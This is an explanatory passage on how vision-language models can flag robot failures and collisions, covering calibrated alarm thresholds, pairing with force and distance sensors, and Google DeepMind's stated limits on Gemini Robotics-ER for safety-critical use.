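Developers can set an alarm threshold from data instead of relying on a model's stated confidence. Conformal prediction is one family of methods for doing this. In a simple version, a developer collects failure scores for 100 successful attempts and sets the threshold so that about five exceed it. About 5% of future successes should then trigger a false alarm, as long as they resemble the original 100. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate failure detectors for the conditions they were built in, so a new kitchen or camera angle could make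 the threshold wrong.

A person can also help the robot recover. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* describes a robot that stops, returns to an earlier safe step and applies a correction. Current models were too limited to make recovery reliable, but accurate, human-level feedback raised task success substantially. This suggests that the robot can use a good diagnosis but VLMs often fail to provide one.

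### Combining the model with other sensors

A force sensor could make a VLM's alarms much more reliable by narrowing down the clips the VLM has to judge. Suppose the sensor detects a jump in force in 1,000 of the 100,000 clips, including all 100 collisions. A VLM that catches 80% of collisions and flags 20% of the other clips would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones. About 31% of its alarms would be right, up from 0.4% without the sensor. The real figure would probably be lower, because clips of firm but intended contact are harder to tell from collisions than ordinary clips are.

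Few studies have measured how well such combinations work. Motion data slightly improved the grader in *Eval-Actions*, and force readings helped GPT-6 Astra much more when it controlled a robot, but neither experiment measured how many accidents the extra data would prevent.

A distance sensor can trigger an emergency stop without waiting for a VLM. The VLM would be more useful before the robot moves, when a three-second delay does little harm. It might recognise a wine glass or a child in the room and lower the speed limit that the conventional system enforces. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that developers could similarly pair Google's first Gemini Robotics-ER model with traditional safety-critical systems.

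### What developers say about deployed use

Google promotes its models for deciding what a robot should do next. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes success detection as the way a robot chooses between retrying a failed attempt and moving on to the next stage. It also reports progress in choosing objects a robot may handle under rules such as "don't handle liquids", a decision the model can make before the robot moves.

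The main industrial example is reading gauges with Boston Dynamics' Spot robot. The model reads instruments correctly 93% of the time when it can zoom in and run calculations, compared with 23% for the previous version. About one reading in 14 is still wrong, but there is usually time to check a gauge again, which is not true of a collision.

Google makes more limited claims about protecting people. On its safety page, Google DeepMind says its models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which no single layer is a perfect barrier.

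Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 bans safety-critical uses. That rules out using the model as an emergency stop wherever a failure could injure someone, but not using it to sort recordings for review.

The Gadgeteer points out that Google has published no success rate for ER 2 in halting a humanoid robot near people. Google has released a benchmark that tests whether models supervising a robot's control model enforce constraints, monitor the surroundings, recognise what is physically feasible and ask a person when unsure.
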